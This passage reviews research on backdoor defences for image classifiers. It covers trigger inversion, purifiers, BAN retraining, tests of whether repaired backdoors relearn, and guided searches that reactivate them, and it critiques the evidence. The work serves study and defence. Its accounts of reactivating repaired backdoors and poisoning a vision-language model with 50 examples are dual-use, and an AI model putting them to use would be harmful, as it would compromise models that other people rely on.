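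Xu, Huang and colleagues tested this on 16 combinations of attack and dataset. Afterwards, the attacker's trigger worked on at most 8.6% of pictures in every case, and benign accuracy fell by less than 5 percentage points. On the full 1,000-class ImageNet, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 4.2% for a patch and from 96.1% to 2.8% for a warp.

Their ablations support the idea that better trigger recovery helps remove the backdoor. Without the step that separates benign features, the recovered trigger pointed to the wrong label more often, and the attack success rate after repair was 84.4% instead of 5.0% for BppAttack and 28.4% instead of 0.9% for the warping attack.

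Repeating the search also lowered the success rate after repair, from 42.3% to 5.0% for BppAttack, from 31.8% to 7.9% for the blend and from 21.5% to 1.4% for the patch. A single recovered trigger apparently misses some of the changes that set off the backdoor, as Qiao and colleagues had found for patches in 2019. The extra rounds also train the network more, which may account for part of the improvement.

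### Cleaning the picture instead of the network

BTI-DBF's second defence leaves the network alone and places a purifier in front of it. The purifier, G, is another U-Net, which learns to undo what the trigger generator does. For each clean picture x, its training loss adds up two sets of terms:

- for the triggered picture: L(f(G(F(x))), y) + ‖A(x) − A(G(F(x)))‖ + ‖x − G(F(x))‖
- for the clean picture: L(f(G(x)), y) + ‖A(x) − A(G(x))‖ + ‖x − G(x)‖

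The first set rewards G for restoring the original picture, its features and its label. The second set stops G from distorting pictures that have no trigger, and benign accuracy fell sharply when Xu, Huang and colleagues left it out.

On CIFAR-10, the purifier reduced attack success rates to between 1.0% and 3.7% and lowered benign accuracy by 2.5 to 5.4 points. The defender can also use it to detect attacks as they happen, by flagging any picture whose predicted label changes after cleaning. This caught between 88.5% and 99.0% of triggered pictures, and at least 91.5% of the flagged pictures carried a trigger.

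The ablation suggests that the purifier does not need a more exact trigger than unlearning does, even though it has to remove the attacker's change from the picture. Without the separation of benign features, the purifier still cut BppAttack's success rate to 3.7%, while unlearning left it at 84.4%. The purifier redraws the whole picture, which probably erases changes as small as BppAttack's whether or not it has learned that particular trigger.

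### Retraining without a trigger

BAN doesn't use a recovered trigger for repair. Xu, Liu and colleagues retrain the network on clean pictures while disturbing its weights with the noise that BAN uses for detection:

minimise over w and b:  L( f(x; w, b), y ) + λ·L( f(x; (1 + δ) ⊙ w, (1 + ξ) ⊙ b), y )

In a backdoored network, the noise (δ and ξ) should activate the neurons that lead to the target label. Training the network to give correct answers with this noise should then weaken those neurons' link to that label. The default λ is 0.5, and retraining takes 25 passes through 5% of the training set.

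Xu, Liu and colleagues compared this with BTI-DBF's unlearning and with ordinary retraining on the same clean pictures. The comparison with ordinary retraining shows how much of a repair comes from retraining alone. The table gives the success rate of the attacker's trigger.

| Trigger | No repair | Clean pictures only | BTI-DBF's unlearning | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 99.4% | 87.8% | 13.1% | 2.0% |
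| Blended pattern | 100% | 99.99% | 100% | 4.1% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 99.4% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 0.9% |
| Input-aware | 97.9% | 0.5% | 1.6% | 1.5% |
| Fewer colour levels (BppAttack) | 99.9% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 2.6% |
| Average benign accuracy | 93.8% | 93.4% | 90.7% | 92.4% |

Most inversion methods struggle to recover the triggers used by the warp, the input-aware attack and BppAttack, yet ordinary retraining removed all three backdoors. A low attack success rate after repair is therefore weak evidence that a method recovered one of these triggers well. The result also depends on how the model is retrained. In the BTI-DBF ablation, when the recovered trigger was poor, BppAttack survived retraining that also included clean pictures.

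The patch and the blend are better tests, because ordinary retraining hardly affected them. BTI-DBF's unlearning helped a lot against the patch but did nothing against the blend. The original BTI-DBF had failed to flag any of the 20 blend networks in the same paper, so it had probably found no useful trigger to unlearn.

Retraining on a badly recovered trigger can also do harm. On Tiny-ImageNet, unlearning with BTI-DBF lowered benign accuracy from 58.3% to 39.5% for a warp backdoor, while ordinary retraining removed the backdoor just as well and left accuracy at 51.5%. On a Swin transformer, the patch backdoor still worked on 99.99% of images after unlearning with BTI-DBF and on 44.1% after ordinary retraining. BAN reduced this to 2.9%, but the blend backdoor still worked on 26.2% of images.

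BAN's results show that a defender can lower the success rate of the attacker's trigger without recovering any trigger. The results come from BAN's designers, who measured only whether the original trigger still works.

### Does a repaired backdoor come back?

Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested how easily a repaired network relearns its backdoor. They repaired networks with patch, blend, hidden-code or clean-label backdoors, then retrained them for five passes on 1,000 pictures, a few of which carried the attacker's trigger and target label. A clean network learned almost nothing of the backdoor from so few examples. Networks repaired with any of five methods, including BTI-DBF's unlearning, quickly regained it. For two of the best repairs, the attack's success rate rose by about 82 and 85 percentage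 points on average.

The attack success rate stayed low in networks that Min and colleagues had repaired with the attacker's real trigger. This is the best evidence that exact recovery matters for a lasting repair. But these networks had just learned the correct labels for pictures with that trigger, so they might be less resistant to a slightly different one.

Min and colleagues explain the difference by how far each repair moves the weights from those of the backdoored network. They propose a repair that computes its training steps at a point between the repaired weights and the backdoored ones, which pushes the network further away. The method uses inverted triggers in place of the real one, and the repaired networks relearned the backdoor less easily. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports similar relearning in models that handle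 images and text, with as few as 50 poisoned examples.

In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) looked directly for the dormant backdoor by measuring how similar the activations of the neurons most involved in it were before and after repair, using triggered images. They scaled the similarity so that a clean network scores 0 and the backdoored network scores 1. If the repaired network's similarity to the backdoored network is 0.9 and the clean network's is 0.4, the repaired network scores (0.9 − 0.4) / (1 − 0.4) = 0.83.

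Scores stayed high even after repairs had cut the attack's success rate to nearly zero. This may be partly because a repaired network starts out as the backdoored one and shares weights with it, while a clean network doesn't. But Zhu and colleagues also found that making the same small change to the attacker's trigger in every picture made it work again.

### Searching along the backdoor direction

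An attacker can use triggers other than the original. Sun and Agarwal (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, made effective alternative triggers without knowing the original. They computed adversarial examples for a smoothed version of the network, and a person then picked out colours or cropped pieces from these to use as triggers.

Abad and colleagues automate the search and guide it with the network's features. They average the features of clean pictures and of the same pictures with the attacker's trigger, and take the direction from one average to the other:

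d = (μ_trig − μ_clean) / ‖μ_trig − μ_clean‖

If the trigger raises a₄ by 4.5 in the four-feature network and changes nothing else, d is (0, 0, 0, 1). Starting from a clean picture with a little random noise, the search then changes the pixels to

maximise over x:  −L( f(x), yₜ ) + β·⟨A(x), d⟩

The first term rewards the target label. The second, an inner product, rewards features that lie further along d, which in the example means a higher a₄. The search takes 200 steps, and in the main tests each colour value can change by at most 32 levels out of 255.

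In a network with a patch backdoor, Abad and colleagues checked the direction by moving the features of 100 clean pictures along d. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% to nearly 100%.

They then repaired ResNet-18 networks with BAN and repeated the search. The table also includes a plain targeted attack, which uses only the first term. All results are for CIFAR-10, where chance is about 10%.

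| Backdoor | Original trigger after BAN | Plain attack before repair | Guided search before repair | Guided search after BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 11.7% | 99.9% | 99.8% | 80.9% |
| Blended pattern | 9.4% | 99.7% | 99.5% | 87.5% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.6% | 100% | 100% | 82.0% |
| Input-aware | 21.1% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 74.2% |

Another repair, NAD, retrains the network to imitate a clean network's inner activations. The guided search succeeded on 63% to 85% of pictures after NAD, and the search also often worked after retraining on the attacker's real trigger. Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs break the link between one trigger and the target label but leave the backdoor in place.

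### The missing test on clean networks

That conclusion assumes that the alternative triggers use the backdoor. They might instead be ordinary adversarial examples, since each is a small change computed for a single picture. Running the same search on clean networks would check this, but Abad and colleagues tested clean networks only with the attackers' original triggers. Neither the paper nor its appendix reports a targeted attack on a clean network.

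A limit of 32 levels allows large changes, but Min and colleagues met the same problem with a limit of 16. They trained a network to produce changes that would reactivate repaired backdoors, and found that the changes also fooled clean networks. They had to add a penalty for changes that fooled a network repaired with the real trigger, using that network as a substitute for a clean one.

(Abad and colleagues don't state the limit for the BAN test. Their appendix gives 8 levels as the default, but the input-aware result of 74.2% is close to what they report at 32 levels after a different repair, and far above the 10.4% at 8 levels.)

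Several of their other results are also consistent with the ordinary explanation. The guided search, which follows the direction d, never had a higher success rate than the plain attack at 32 levels on ResNet-18, across four backdoors and three datasets. It moved features further along d, but it was built to do that. Movement along d also isn't specific to a backdoor, because d mainly raises the target label's score, and any successful targeted attack has to raise that score relative to the others. In the four-feature network, a₄ could just as well be the feature that responds to aeroplane wings.

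When Abad and colleagues ran untargeted attacks on the backdoored networks, the backdoor's target label was among the least common results. For the warp, only 1.03% of images ended up with that label. If the backdoor had made the target label unusually easy to reach, we would expect the opposite. They argue that an untargeted attack stops at the nearest wrong class and that the backdoor region isn't near most images. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the targeted search enters that region.

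Abad and colleagues also retrained networks on the alternative triggers, limited to 8 levels. On the patch network, those triggers still worked on 97.7% of pictures afterwards. They see this as a sign of a wide backdoor region that remains after the loss of any one trigger. But changes computed separately for each picture may have no common pattern for the network to unlearn, so a clean network might behave the same way.

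The paper's argument that alternative triggers are inevitable is an interpretation, although its abstract claims a proof. The argument assumes that triggered pictures mostly move along d and that many pixel changes can produce the same movement. This interpretation is reasonable, and the repeated inversions of BTI-DBF and the relearning tests of Min and colleagues both suggest that part of a backdoor can survive repair. The 74% to 87% after BAN adds little to this evidence, because nobody knows what the figure would be without a backdoor.

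Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence they could still look for is a single alternative trigger that works on many pictures and networks. A simpler test would be to run the guided search on clean networks that have gone through the same repair, using the average features of the target class to set the direction. They could also run the plain attack on a repaired network towards each of the nine other labels. If it succeeded as often for those labels as for the attacker's, the high success rate would not be evidence of a surviving backdoor.
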